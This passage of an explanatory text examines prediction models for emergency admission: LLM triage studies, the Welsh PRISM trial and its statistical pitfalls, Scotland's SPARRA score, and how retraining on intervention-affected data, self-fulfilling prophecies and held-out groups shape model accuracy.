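Software can also forecast at triage whether the doctor will admit the patient, which gives the hospital a few hours to find a bed. Nover and colleagues (2025) compared such a model with nurses at Mount Sinai in New York. According to epocrates' summary of the study, the model was trained on 1.8 million past visits, and the comparison covered 46,912 new ones in September and October 2024. Nurses predicted correctly in 81.6% of cases and identified 64.8% of admissions, compared with 85.4% and 70.8% for the model. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's was no better than using the model's alone.

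These percentages imply that about 200 of every 1,000 visits ended in admission. Over those 1,000 visits, the model would find roughly 12 more admissions than the nurses and raise about 25 fewer false alarms. That is a real improvement, but whether it frees a bed earlier depends on what the bed manager does with the predictions. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes a tool that Raven and colleagues (2026) studied in use. Its predictions of admission were accurate, but few staff used it and it had little effect on how the department ran. Van Der Haas et al. (2026) see significant potential for a Dutch model to shorten the wait for an admission decision, but they analysed past records and call for tests in live departments. Raven and colleagues' findings suggest that much of this time might not be saved in practice.

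### Asking a language model whether to admit

General-purpose language models need no training on a hospital's own records, so a doctor can paste in a patient's notes and ask whether to admit. Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on records from the University of California, San Francisco. The models received the patient's history and examination findings from the first doctor's note. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the treating doctors had done. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) read the same notes and answered the same question.

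One test used 1,000 visits with the department's normal mix of patients, 238 of which ended in admission. The researchers tried four wordings of the question. The table shows GPT-4-turbo's results for the plainest wording and for the one that gave the highest accuracy.

| Per 1,000 visits | Resident | GPT-4-turbo, plain question | GPT-4-turbo, best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions identified | 151 | 237 | 232 |
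| Admissions missed | 87 | 1 | 6 |
| Unnecessary admissions | 79 | 568 | 417 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 43% | 58% |

When simply asked whether to admit each patient, GPT-4-turbo recommended admission for 805 of the 1,000 and GPT-3.5-turbo for 951. Telling the models to suggest admission only if absolutely required reduced the excess recommendations by less than half.

*Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) reports that the same research group had earlier found that GPT-4 could pick the more urgent of two emergency patients about as well as a doctor could. Choosing the sicker of two people is almost exactly what the AUROC measures. A model can do that well and still answer a yes-or-no question badly, because a yes-or-no answer also needs a threshold. The figures in the table fit this explanation. If the resident had admitted extra patients at random until there were 417 unnecessary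 admissions, the resident would have found about 194 of the 238 real ones. GPT-4-turbo found 232, so it was using real information in the notes but setting the threshold for admission far too low.

One reason, according to Williams in HCPLive (2024), is that the models learned from the internet, where responsible medical sites tell worried readers to see a doctor. That advice is sensible for the public but doesn't much help a doctor who already has the patient in the emergency department.

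Some of the decisions counted as mistakes in the table may not be mistakes. The resident, working only from notes, disagreed with the treating doctors about 166 of the 1,000 patients, and a different doctor at the bedside might also have disagreed about some of those patients.

### What each mistake costs

Accuracy weights missed and unnecessary admissions equally, but INFORMS (2026) notes that underestimating a patient's risk can be fatal, while overestimating it may mean only some extra tests. Williams and colleagues stress that unnecessary investigation and treatment can also injure patients, besides using up beds and money.

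Let *k* be the harm of a wrongful discharge divided by the harm of an unnecessary admission, and let *p* be the chance that a patient needs the bed. If one unnecessary admission counts as one unit of harm, sending the patient home has an expected harm of *p* × *k*, and admitting has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Admission is the better choice when

*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

The probability of need at which a doctor should admit a patient depends on the relative harms of a wrongful discharge and an unnecessary admission. A doctor who thinks a wrongful discharge is four times as bad as an unnecessary admission should admit when the patient has at least a 20% chance of needing it, and one who thinks it is 99 times as bad should admit at 1%. Net benefit weighs the two errors in the same way.

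Whether GPT-4-turbo does less harm than the resident depends on the ratio *k*. In the test of 1,000 visits, the resident's mistakes add up to 87*k* + 79 units of harm, and those of GPT-4-turbo with the best wording add up to 6*k* + 417. The resident does less harm until *k* reaches about 4.2, after which the model does. Once *k* passes about 30, the model does less harm with the plain question, which led to only one missed admission, than with the better wording. Above 194, admitting everyone without consulting the model would do the least harm.

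A death is far worse than a wasted night in hospital, but *k* may still be modest, because most people whom a doctor wrongly sends home don't die. Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious injury from a wrongful discharge is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. If 2% of wrongly discharged patients suffer one, *k* is 2 and the resident's way of deciding is better. If 10% do, *k* is 10 and the model's is better. Williams and colleagues' data can't be used to estimate this percentage, because they record where patients went and not what would have happened to them somewhere else. Coussens and Ly's results suggest that *k* is low for borderline patients with chest pain, because those who saw doctors with high admission rates were no less likely to die. For a patient with obvious sepsis, *k* is surely much higher. It would therefore make more sense to set a ratio for each kind of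 complaint than to use one for the whole department.

The harm of an unnecessary admission also changes during the day. When beds are free, it may be an unpleasant night and a large bill for the patient. When the hospital is full, each extra admission keeps someone else waiting on a trolley in the emergency department, so *k* falls and the threshold should rise. Even with the best prompt wording, GPT-4-turbo would have admitted 649 patients where the hospital had admitted 238, and few hospitals would have enough beds for that. A hospital can adjust the threshold if a model reports a probability, but Williams and colleagues asked for a yes or no, so they could adjust only the wording of the question.

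### Language models since 2024

Later studies have mostly put triage questions to newer models, and the results vary a good deal. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared ChatGPT 4o and xAI's Grok 3 with nurses on about 1,500 children, taking a physician's choice of triage level as correct. ChatGPT matched the physician for 76.1% of the children, the nurses for 53.1% and Grok for 47.0%. By this standard, a nurse who spotted an illness that the physician had missed would be counted as wrong.

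INFORMS describes a more cautious system. It chose the exact urgency level in 56% of cases, compared with 59% for people, and rated only 2 patients in 100 as less urgent than they were. By the reasoning above, that may be a good trade when patients arrive, because a false alarm often means only that a doctor sees the patient earlier. The same caution would have much more serious consequences in decisions about beds.

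Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas judged AI models by what later happened to the patients. They took real records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, but of whom only one got worse. They asked the models which patient to see first, then changed a single detail in the record and asked again. Across 221,556 such tests, one stigmatising detail moved some of the patients who were about to deteriorate down the queue. Nothing else in the record had changed, so the detail must have caused the shift. RISKINDEX can't fail in this way because it uses only age, sex and laboratory values, whereas a model that uses clinical notes also takes in whatever the staff who wrote them thought of the patient.

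Newer models also reason better. Coronis Health's *AI in the ER* describes a 2026 Harvard study in which o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to work through problems step by step, matched or surpassed doctors at emergency triage, choosing tests and managing cases. Even o1-preview is an old model, and the error rates in all these studies are probably a poor guide to how the latest models would perform. But better reasoning alone won't give a model the ratio of harms, because that ratio depends on the patient and on how full the hospital is.

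Doctors may not keep using a decision support tool, even if the hospital introduces it safely. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) reports on a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large specialist hospital. The hospital introduced the system safely, but doctors used it less and less during the pilot.

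## The Welsh trial in which an admission-risk tool was followed by more admissions

A doctor in the emergency department has hours to decide whether a patient needs a bed, but a general practitioner (GP) who knows which patients are likely to need one in the coming year may have time to prevent some admissions. Health policy in England and Wales has encouraged GPs to look for such patients since the mid-2000s. About half of emergency admissions in England come from 5% of the population, and by one estimate a fifth of admissions are avoidable. It therefore seemed sensible to use software to find that 5% and look after them better.

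Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, 2018) tested an admission-risk tool in south Wales and concluded that introducing it increased emergency admissions.

### What the practices received

The software was the Predictive RIsk Stratification Model (PRISM). Its developers used the anonymised records of 300,000 people, a tenth of the Welsh population. They drew on hospital stays, outpatient visits, GP records and an index of local deprivation, and kept the 37 variables that predicted best. Each month the NHS Wales Informatics Service recalculated every patient's risk of an emergency admission within the next year and sorted each practice's patients into four groups. Group 4 was the 0.5% at highest risk, group 3 the next 4.5%, group 2 the next 15% and group 1 the remaining 80%. An average practice in the trial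 had about 7,200 patients, so about 35 were in group 4. Their average predicted risk was 61%.

PRISM's c-statistic (AUROC) was 0.749 in a test on 51,600 patients. That is similar to other such tools, though the best have exceeded 0.8. PRISM underestimated risk for high-risk patients and overestimated it for the lowest-risk ones. These errors matter little for a list of the 0.5% of patients at highest predicted risk, because the list depends only on the order of the scores.

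GPs could look up the scores on a secure website. The trial team gave each practice a training session, a handbook, and access to a help desk and two local GPs who advised on using the tool. During the training, the trial team suggested home visits, appointments arranged by the practice and team meetings about individual patients, but each practice could choose how to respond to the scores.

The tool arrived alongside a payment from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays British GPs for meeting set targets. To earn it in 2013/14, Welsh practices had to list the 5% of their patients at significant risk of an unplanned admission, write a management plan for at least a tenth of those, and hold four meetings during the year to review their care (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018, *Predictive risk stratification model*, the full report of the trial). A tenth of that 5% is 0.5%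 of a practice's patients, the size of PRISM's top group.

### Bringing in practices by random order

The PRISMATIC trial team invited all 77 practices in one health board, and 32 volunteered. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every practice starts without the intervention and switches to it at a randomly assigned time. The team grouped the practices into 11 clusters and gave one cluster after another access to PRISM over about a year. The two GP advisers' own practices went first, outside the random order.

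The design lets researchers compare practices that have the tool with practices that don't yet have it, and each practice with its own earlier results. Every practice eventually gets the tool, which helps with recruitment. But the months with the tool come later, on average, than the months without it. If admissions are rising everywhere, the tool will seem to raise them unless the analysis correctly adjusts for the trend. Snooks and colleagues adjusted for trend and season, among other things.

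The researchers used linked health records to follow all 230,099 people registered with the practices on 1 February 2013 until the end of September 2014. The average patient spent 226 days in the control phase, before the practice was due to receive PRISM, and 364 days in the intervention phase.

### More admissions, at least on one scale

In the main analysis, emergency admissions were 1% higher in the intervention phase than in the control phase, emergency department attendances and days in hospital were both 3% higher, and outpatient visits were 5% higher. Health care cost £76 more per person per year (95% confidence interval £46 to £106), although PRISM itself cost only 11p per person in its first year. There was no evidence of a difference in deaths, with 9.25 per 1,000 people per year in the intervention phase and 9.58 in the control phase.

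A sample of patients also filled in questionnaires. With PRISM, satisfaction was slightly lower and physical health appeared to be better. But in both phases, the lowest-risk patients, whose average age was 37, reported the worst physical health, and the highest-risk patients, whose average age was 70, reported the best. This is the opposite of what would be expected, so the apparent improvement is hard to trust.

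The results for emergency admissions differ by risk group and by method of analysis.

| Risk group | Admissions per person per year, control | Same, intervention | Adjusted difference (95% interval) | Adjusted difference, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest 80%) | 0.064 | 0.066 | +0.002 (−0.002 to 0.006) | +0.006 |
| 2 (next 15%) | 0.294 | 0.366 | +0.053 (0.009 to 0.097) | +0.026 |
| 3 (next 4.5%) | 1.066 | 1.051 | −0.035 (−0.204 to 0.134) | +0.061 |
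| 4 (top 0.5%) | 3.482 | 3.300 | −0.063 (−1.216 to 1.090) | +0.110 |
| Everyone | 0.161 | 0.167 | +0.005 (−0.007 to 0.016) | +0.011 |

In groups 3 and 4, the ordinary estimates show slightly fewer admissions with PRISM, while the log-scale estimates show more. The log-scale increases are statistically significant in every group. On the ordinary scale, the increase is significant only in group 2, and the overall increase is not significant.

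Snooks and colleagues preferred the log scale because more than 90% of people had no emergency admission and a few had many, so a handful of patients could greatly change an ordinary average. They replaced each person's yearly admission rate, y, with ln(1 + y), which reduces the influence of very high rates. In principle, both sets of results could be correct, since the log average could rise while the ordinary one fell if slightly more people had a first admission and the patients admitted most often had fewer repeat admissions.

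The different lengths of the two phases offer a simpler explanation. Imagine 1,000 people whose risk never changes, and suppose that 62 of them have one admission in a phase of 226 days. At the same pace, 100 would have one in a phase of 364 days. One admission in 226 days is a yearly rate of 1.62, and one in 364 days is a rate of 1.00. The ordinary averages agree:

62 × 1.62/1,000 ≈ 100 × 1.00/1,000 ≈ 0.10.

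The log averages do not:

62 × ln(2.62)/1,000 ≈ 0.060, but 100 × ln(2.00)/1,000 ≈ 0.069.

The result for the longer phase is about a sixth higher, although nobody's risk has changed. In the trial, the unadjusted log averages were 0.0566 in the control phase and 0.0664 in the intervention phase, a 17% difference. The log-scale model adjusted for season and trend but not separately for the length of the phase, so the extra length could account for most or all of the reported increase. It would also make the increase look larger in the higher-risk groups, because the distortion grows with the number of admissions.

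A summary by NIHR, the public body that funded the trial, has a similar problem. It reports that 7.1% of people had at least one emergency admission in the intervention phase, compared with 4.7% in the control phase, but these percentages don't account for the different lengths of time over which admissions could occur. At an unchanged rate, 4.7% over 226 days would become roughly 7% over 364 days.

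The ordinary estimates are therefore a better guide to the number of admissions. The overall difference of 0.005 is an increase of about 3%, with an interval from a 4% fall to a 10% rise. The policy was meant to reduce admissions, and the trial makes a large overall reduction very unlikely, but it gives much weaker evidence of harm than the headline result suggests. For the top group, the interval runs from 35% fewer admissions to 31% more, so the trial was too small to tell whether reviewing these patients substantially reduced or increased their admissions.

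The increase in cost doesn't depend on the log scale, so it deserves more weight. But the unadjusted difference was only £13 per person, and most of the £76 comes from the adjustments. Group 1, the people whom practices had least reason to review, accounts for about 60% of the increase. A general rise in the use of health care that the statistical model didn't remove would be more likely to produce this pattern than a list of high-risk patients.

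### Could the tool have caused the increase?

Snooks and colleagues suggest that PRISM and the payments together alerted GPs to needs they had missed and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. This did happen to some patients. One GP told the trial's interviewers that the practice had called people in to write care plans and then admitted some of them because they looked unwell. If those patients needed hospital care, the extra admissions benefited them.

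If this were the main cause, the patients on the lists should have had more contact with their GPs. But in group 4, the patients at the top of the list, the number of days per year on which GPs recorded any activity fell from 79 to 67, and the adjusted estimate also shows a fall. The measure is crude, since a long home visit counts the same as a repeat prescription, but it shows no sign of a surge in attention to these patients.

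Staff logged in to PRISM so rarely that a direct effect is even harder to believe. Across the 32 practices, 58 staff registered to use it and logged in 260 times in all, which is about eight times per practice, or once every six weeks. If PRISM added £76 per person per year, each log-in would have led to roughly £64,000 of extra health care. Log-ins understate the tool's influence somewhat, because most practices printed a list and could use it for months. But a typical list for the payment scheme named only a few dozen people out of 7,200.

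The reviews may have taken up time that GPs would otherwise have spent on other patients, who went to hospital instead. The rise in group 2 fits this idea, since most of these patients fell outside the 5% that practices had to list. But an average practice recorded activity on about 100,000 patient-days a year, so reviewing 35 patients, even several times each, would hardly have reduced the care of everyone else.

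A shortage of community services is a better explanation for the absence of benefit. The health board had planned to give practices more access to community teams of nurses, therapists and social care staff, but this did not happen. A GP who identified a frail patient at high risk often had little new to offer. Some GPs also thought that the highest-risk patients were already receiving all the help available and that those at medium risk had more to gain, since a high risk of admission cannot always be reduced. These problems could explain why admissions didn't fall, but not why they rose, because patients who receive the same care as before should not be admitted more often.

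The trial can't separate the effect of PRISM from that of the payments, because practices did not have to identify or review high-risk patients until PRISM was installed. According to the full report, every practice used PRISM to meet the payment targets, but only two said they still used it regularly after the reporting period ended. The others gave reasons including a lack of time, out-of-date data and poor links with their own records system. So for the last months of the trial, the intervention phase included many practices that had PRISM but had stopped using it.

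The evidence suggests that a list, a payment and a few meetings changed the care of very few patients and had little effect on admissions in either direction. PRISM's accuracy was not the main obstacle, because even a model with an AUROC of 0.9 would have given a somewhat better list to the same overstretched GPs.

Earlier research gave little reason to expect a better result. Snooks and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 2015 and found 11 studies of such tools in use, none of which compared care with and without the risk scores. The randomised trials among them had used a tool to choose patients for both arms, so they could test the care that followed but not the tool. A separate review of 36 programmes that gave high-risk patients a case manager found slightly higher satisfaction but no reduction in hospital use. Some results are more hopeful. *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk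 Stratification Models* (Kingston, Snooks and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which the patients chosen for extra care had a lower risk of admission, though other patients did not, and a US study in which admissions fell gradually. Most studies have followed patients for less than a year, which may be too short to detect a gradual fall.

### What England spent, and the follow-up study

England committed £480 million to a three-year scheme that began in 2014, before this evidence was available. The scheme paid practices to keep a register of patients at high risk of unplanned admission and to manage their care. More than 95% of practices took part, and most used a predictive tool to choose the patients. A planned national evaluation never took place.

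Wales stopped its planned introduction of such tools because of the trial. Snooks, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, estimate that this saves £220 million a year. That is a little over £70 for each of about three million people in Wales, so the estimate is only as reliable as the trial's finding on costs. Stopping was reasonable even if the true saving is far smaller, because nobody had shown a benefit. In the rest of the United Kingdom, more than two-thirds of practices have access to at least one such tool. Kingston and colleagues report that the health service has recently introduced a new AI tool across South-West England.

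The follow-up study, PRISMATIC 2, looks for the same effects across England. It uses hospital records from 2010 to 2021 for about 200 areas, each of which approved a risk tool on a known date, and tests whether the trend in emergency admissions changed after that date. Nearly every English practice joined the payment scheme, but the approval dates varied, so this comparison has a better chance than the Welsh trial of separating the tool's effect from that of the payments. However, an approval date does not show whether any GP logged in to the tool.

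A second part of the study covers about 30 areas that approved a tool in May or June 2014, and compares the patients GPs sent to hospital in the two years before and after approval. About ten areas that approved a tool much later, or never, serve as controls. If GPs had become more cautious, the patients they admitted after approval should be less ill on average than those admitted before. If GPs were finding illness they had previously missed, the new patients should be about as ill as the earlier ones. The researchers also planned to interview about 48 health workers, and to ask patients how they would feel about being told their own scores.

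The study had a grant of £828,912 and was due to finish in July 2025. Its web page, PRIME Centre Wales' *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, still listed the study's outputs as "To follow" in June 2026.

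## Scotland's admission score and predictions that change their own outcomes

Scotland has used a score similar to PRISM since 2006. SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland recalculates it every month for about 80% of residents. GPs can look up their own patients' scores, which run from 1 to 99, according to *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*.

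Researchers developing the fourth version of SPARRA realised that use of the third might have distorted their training data. If GPs had acted on high scores and kept some patients out of hospital, the records would show people with serious risk factors and no admission. A model trained on those records would underestimate the risk associated with those factors.

### What the fourth version added

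*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built version 4 from national health records for 2013 to 2018. After exclusions, the data covered 4.8 million people. For each of three dates, the team used up to three years of earlier records as inputs and checked what happened in the following year. The inputs included age, sex, local deprivation, earlier hospital visits, long-term conditions and prescriptions. Scotland doesn't collect GP records centrally, so the model had no blood test results or smoking status.

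The label was an emergency admission or death within the year, which occurred in 9% of cases. The team included deaths because otherwise a person who died at home without being admitted would have counted as a success.

To summarise thousands of possible diagnoses and drugs, the score's developers used a topic model, a method for sorting documents by subject. It treated each person as a document and their diagnoses and prescriptions as words, and found 30 groups of diagnoses and prescriptions that tended to occur together. The developers then trained eight prediction models and combined them in a weighted sum, in which only the models based on decision trees had more than negligible weight.

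Version 4 had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. A regression model trained on the new data reached 0.788, so more than a third of this small gain didn't require complex methods. The difference matters more among the people with the highest predicted risk, whom GPs are likely to look at. Of the 50,000 people each version rated most at risk, about 4,000 more in version 4's group went on to be admitted or die.

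Liley, Bohner and colleagues also estimate that a programme aiming to prevent 3,000 admissions could approach about 1,500 fewer patients if it used version 4 of the score. They assume that 20% of admissions are avoidable and that approaching a patient always prevents an avoidable admission. That looks very optimistic given the results of the Welsh trial.

Version 4 was better calibrated too, especially for people with an observed risk of around 50%. But GPs could see version 3 scores throughout the period the data covered. If they prevented admissions among high scorers, version 3 would appear to overestimate risk for the patients they had helped, and some of version 4's advantage would come from training on data that already reflected the effects of using version 3.

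### How a useful score spoils its successor

Suppose 1,000 patients share certain risk factors, and 40% of them will have an emergency admission within a year under usual care. (These figures are invented.) The old model correctly predicts 40%. Their GPs respond with regular home visits, which halve the risk, so 200 patients go to hospital instead of 400. Developers then train a new model on that year's records, and it predicts a risk of 20%. The GPs see the lower score and stop the visits. The next year, 400 patients go to hospital.

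The first prediction was self-defeating, because the response to it prevented the outcome it predicted. The second described the data accurately, but it estimated the risk with home visits, and the GPs read it as the risk without them. The records used to train the pneumonia model also didn't show the effect of past treatment, but in the home-visit example the earlier model had prompted the treatment.

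If X is a patient's recorded data, version 3 estimates P(admission | X), while version 4 estimates P(admission | X, GPs have seen the version 3 score). Version 3 largely avoided the problem because earlier versions of SPARRA covered less than 30% of the population.

The new model's error depends on how many GPs act. If they had visited only 50 of the 1,000 patients, admissions would have fallen from 400 to 390 and the new model would predict 39%. Staff at the Welsh practices seldom logged in to PRISM, so their data would have been almost undistorted. Liley, Bohner and colleagues can't measure the effect in Scotland because GPs everywhere there have access to version 3.

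As a safeguard, the team proposed showing GPs the higher of the two scores. In the example, the GPs would still see 40% and continue their visits. This slightly lowers the AUROC and slightly worsens calibration. Ideally, GPs would act on the version 3 score first and then on the version 4 score, which predicts the risk remaining after that first response, but the team considered this impractical.

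Showing the higher score makes sense as a stopgap, but version 3 dates from 2012, and if a condition has become less dangerous since then, the old score will keep overstating its risk. The higher of two imperfect estimates also tends to be too high. A fifth version would have the same problem as the fourth, and if its developers added a third score to the comparison, the scores GPs see would rise further.

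It is unclear whether GPs have version 4 yet. Institute of Genetics and Cancer's *AI tool predicts risk of emergency hospital visits* announced it as the first update in 12 years. Holyrood's *Scottish researchers develop AI-powered tool to break ground in predictive care* reported that Public Health Scotland would soon start promoting it. Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, an undated page by some of the developers, still says version 4 will soon replace version 3 and doesn't mention the higher-score rule.

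### Retraining over and over

What happens if developers keep retraining in this way? Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call the practice naive updating and work out its long-run effects. Let ρ be the predicted risk for one type of patient, and h(ρ) the actual risk after doctors have responded to that prediction. A retrained model that fits its data perfectly will predict

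ρ(new) = h(ρ(old)).

A higher prediction leads to more intervention and therefore a lower actual risk, so there is exactly one value at which the prediction matches the outcome. If raising the prediction by one percentage point near that value lowers the actual risk by one point or more, the predictions don't settle there unless they start there, and they end up alternating between two other values. If doctors change their treatment little enough in response to the prediction, the predictions converge.

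The home visits can illustrate both patterns. In the first column below, GPs provide all the visits at a score of 40% and none at 20%. In the second, the share they provide is proportional to the score, with half at 20% and all at 40%.

| Model | Prediction, all-or-nothing visits | Prediction, proportional visits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 20% | 20% |
| Third | 40% | 30% |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% |
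| Fifth | 40% | 27.5% |

The second column settles at about 26.7%. The model is then well calibrated, and retraining no longer changes it. But patients receive only two-thirds of the visits, and 267 in 1,000 go to hospital, compared with 200 under the first model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated ends up with a stable score of about 30% and a milder treatment than they need.

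Liley, Emerson and colleagues also simulated doctors who move a fixed amount of help from low-risk to high-risk patients. The predictions converged for some kinds of patient and kept swinging for others. They proved that a better method of fitting the model can make measured performance worse once doctors act on the scores, so a hospital might reject an update that was an improvement.

The mathematics assumes that the underlying risks and the doctors' habits stay the same, and that each round involves new patients. Real swings would probably be smaller. A GP who has visited a frail patient for a year knows why that patient has stayed out of hospital and may keep visiting whatever the new score is. The danger is greater when an automatic rule ends the visits, or when the patient has just moved to a new practice.

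### Withholding care from patients with a poor prognosis

A high predicted risk can lead to less care. When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, doctors may keep it for patients who are likely to do well. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. If the treatment would have helped them, withholding it makes the poor prognosis come true.

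van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the usual accuracy checks can miss this. Their example is again radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours, which shorten life but respond better to the treatment. Suppose a cancer centre has always given everyone radiotherapy, and a model correctly predicts that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones will survive six months. The centre wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. The table compares its options, using invented figures for 1,000 patients of each kind.

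| Who receives radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 600 | 400 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only | 600 | 200 | 0.71 |
| Fast-growing only | 550 | 400 | 0.58 |

If the centre treats the patients with the better prognosis, 200 more people die, but the AUROC rises because the two groups' survival rates are further apart. If it treats the other group instead, 50 more people die and the AUROC falls.

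Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting. The model's single feature, the treatment and the outcome are all yes-or-no, and the mix of patients doesn't change. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, so treatment changes for only one of the two groups. They call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before, and *harmful* if a group's outcomes get worse. Their main theorem is that some models are both. A high AUROC before deployment doesn't rule this out, even in external validation.

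In this setting, whether a change in AUROC is good news depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Doctors used to treat no one | Doctors used to treat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Rise means harm, fall means benefit | Rise means benefit, fall means harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Rise means benefit, fall means harm | Rise means harm, fall means benefit |

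The radiotherapy model belongs at the bottom right, where a rise in AUROC means harm. The home visits belong at the top left. If the GPs also have 1,000 patients with a steady 10% risk, successful visits to the high-risk group lower the model's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.60. A health service that judged models by AUROC alone would keep the radiotherapy model and drop the model guiding the home visits, even though those visits were preventing admissions.

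These reversals can occur with ordinary treatments. In numerical experiments with treatments that helped on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC had risen by more than 0.1. Some harmful self-fulfilling cases occurred even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. But doctors in most hospitals already treat some patients and not others, and most models use many inputs. The proofs cover neither case, so few hospitals could look up their own model in the table.

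### What calibration can reveal

Checking calibration would have revealed the radiotherapy problem, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. It would also have flagged the home visits as a problem, because the model predicted that 40% of patients would be admitted and only 20% were. The errors are equally large, but the first represents 200 deaths and the second 200 avoided admissions. The direction of the error therefore matters, though it is informative only if nothing else changed at the same time.

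Under a second theorem, a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment stays the same or the change in treatment doesn't affect the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

That conclusion goes too far, because a treatment can have drawbacks that the predicted outcome doesn't include. The pneumonia project was meant to send low-risk patients home without changing how many died. Had it succeeded, its model would have remained calibrated while saving many people a hospital stay. The theorem shows that such a model hasn't changed the outcome it predicts, but using the model may still have spared patients side effects or freed beds.

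Retraining also stops calibration checks from revealing the harm. A retrained radiotherapy model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, doctors would keep withholding treatment, and the prediction would be right every year. The theorem of Liley, Emerson and colleagues doesn't cover this loop because it assumes that a higher predicted risk leads to more help. Here the predictions needn't swing back and forth, and they can stay accurate indefinitely while the policy harms patients.

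### Holding some patients out

One remedy is to withhold the score from some patients. Staff give this held-out group their usual care, and developers retrain the model on that group alone. In the home-visit example, 40% of the held-out patients would still go to hospital, so the new model would correctly predict 40%.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that developers have to create such a group deliberately. Patients who had a score but received no extra care are not a suitable substitute, presumably because their doctors had reasons for not giving it. Scotland also could not use the residents who have no SPARRA score. They are mostly people with little or no contact with the health service, and those the version 4 team excluded had an event rate of 3.4%, compared with 8.9% among those it included.

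A larger group gives a better model but deprives more people of the score. Suppose each of n held-out patients loses one unit of benefit, and each of the N others loses c/n units because a model trained on n people is imperfect. The total loss is roughly

n + cN/n,

which is smallest when n = √(cN). With a million patients and c = 100, the best size is 10,000, or 1% of the population. A group ten times smaller or larger would cost about five times as much.

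Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues analyse a fuller version in which risks also drift over time. They prove that with held-out groups, growth in the total loss can be limited to N^(2/3), where N is the population size, so a population 1,000 times as large would lose 100 times as much. With any method that leaves a lasting error in the score, the loss grows in proportion to the population.

Their proof assumes that the underlying risks drift by a meaningful amount. When Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained a SPARRA-like model on data up to May 2014 and applied it to new records over the next three years, its accuracy didn't decline significantly. A health service whose model stays accurate this long can avoid much of the problem by retraining it rarely.

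The ethical objection to held-out groups is that doctors owe each patient the best care available. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues discuss a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Some held-out women would miss a drug that might have protected them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that going without a held-out group also harms patients, since an inaccurate update may underestimate risk for people throughout the population.

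They compare three ways of choosing the group. Picking individuals at random gives the most representative data, but without their consent. Picking whole hospitals or areas at random lets each doctor treat all their patients alike, but it makes patients' care depend on where they live and gives a less representative sample. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from everyone else, so the new model may be less accurate for groups that are less likely to volunteer. Consent doesn't justify holding patients out when the likely harm is serious.

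Withholding SPARRA scores from a held-out group is probably only a small ethical problem, because the Welsh trial found no sign that patients benefit when GPs receive such scores. But a score that changes nothing also doesn't distort the data used to train its successor. A held-out group is most needed when a score is effective, which is also when withholding the score is hardest to justify.

### Recording actions, causal predictions and trials

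Developers could instead record what doctors did in response to each score and include it in the model. No patient would have to go without the score, but staff would have to document their reasons as well as their actions. Chislett and colleagues consider this impractical in most of the UK health service, which lacks the necessary digital systems. It is also hard to say how much a score influenced a decision, such as one to operate.

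With good enough records, developers could train the model to predict each patient's risk with and without the intervention, which would have prevented the misunderstanding about home visits. But if GPs visit everyone with a score above 40%, the records contain no unvisited patients above that score, and the model has to extrapolate their risk without a visit. If the model's assumptions are wrong, patients may be undertreated without anyone intending or noticing it.

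Van Amsterdam and colleagues again favour a trial that randomises clinicians' access to the model. The score could help or harm patients, so both withholding it and using it carry risk. Such a trial is therefore easiest to defend while nobody knows which arm is better off. Its result applies to the version tested, and clinicians may make different decisions with a retrained model.

The control arm of such a trial is also a held-out group. Public Health Scotland could withhold SPARRA from a random selection of practices when it introduces version 4, and use data from their patients both to measure the score's effect and to train version 5. It would have to wait for the effects of version 3 to wear off, since GPs will remember which patients that version flagged and may already have care plans for them.

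## Readmission scores and the difference between high risk and preventable risk

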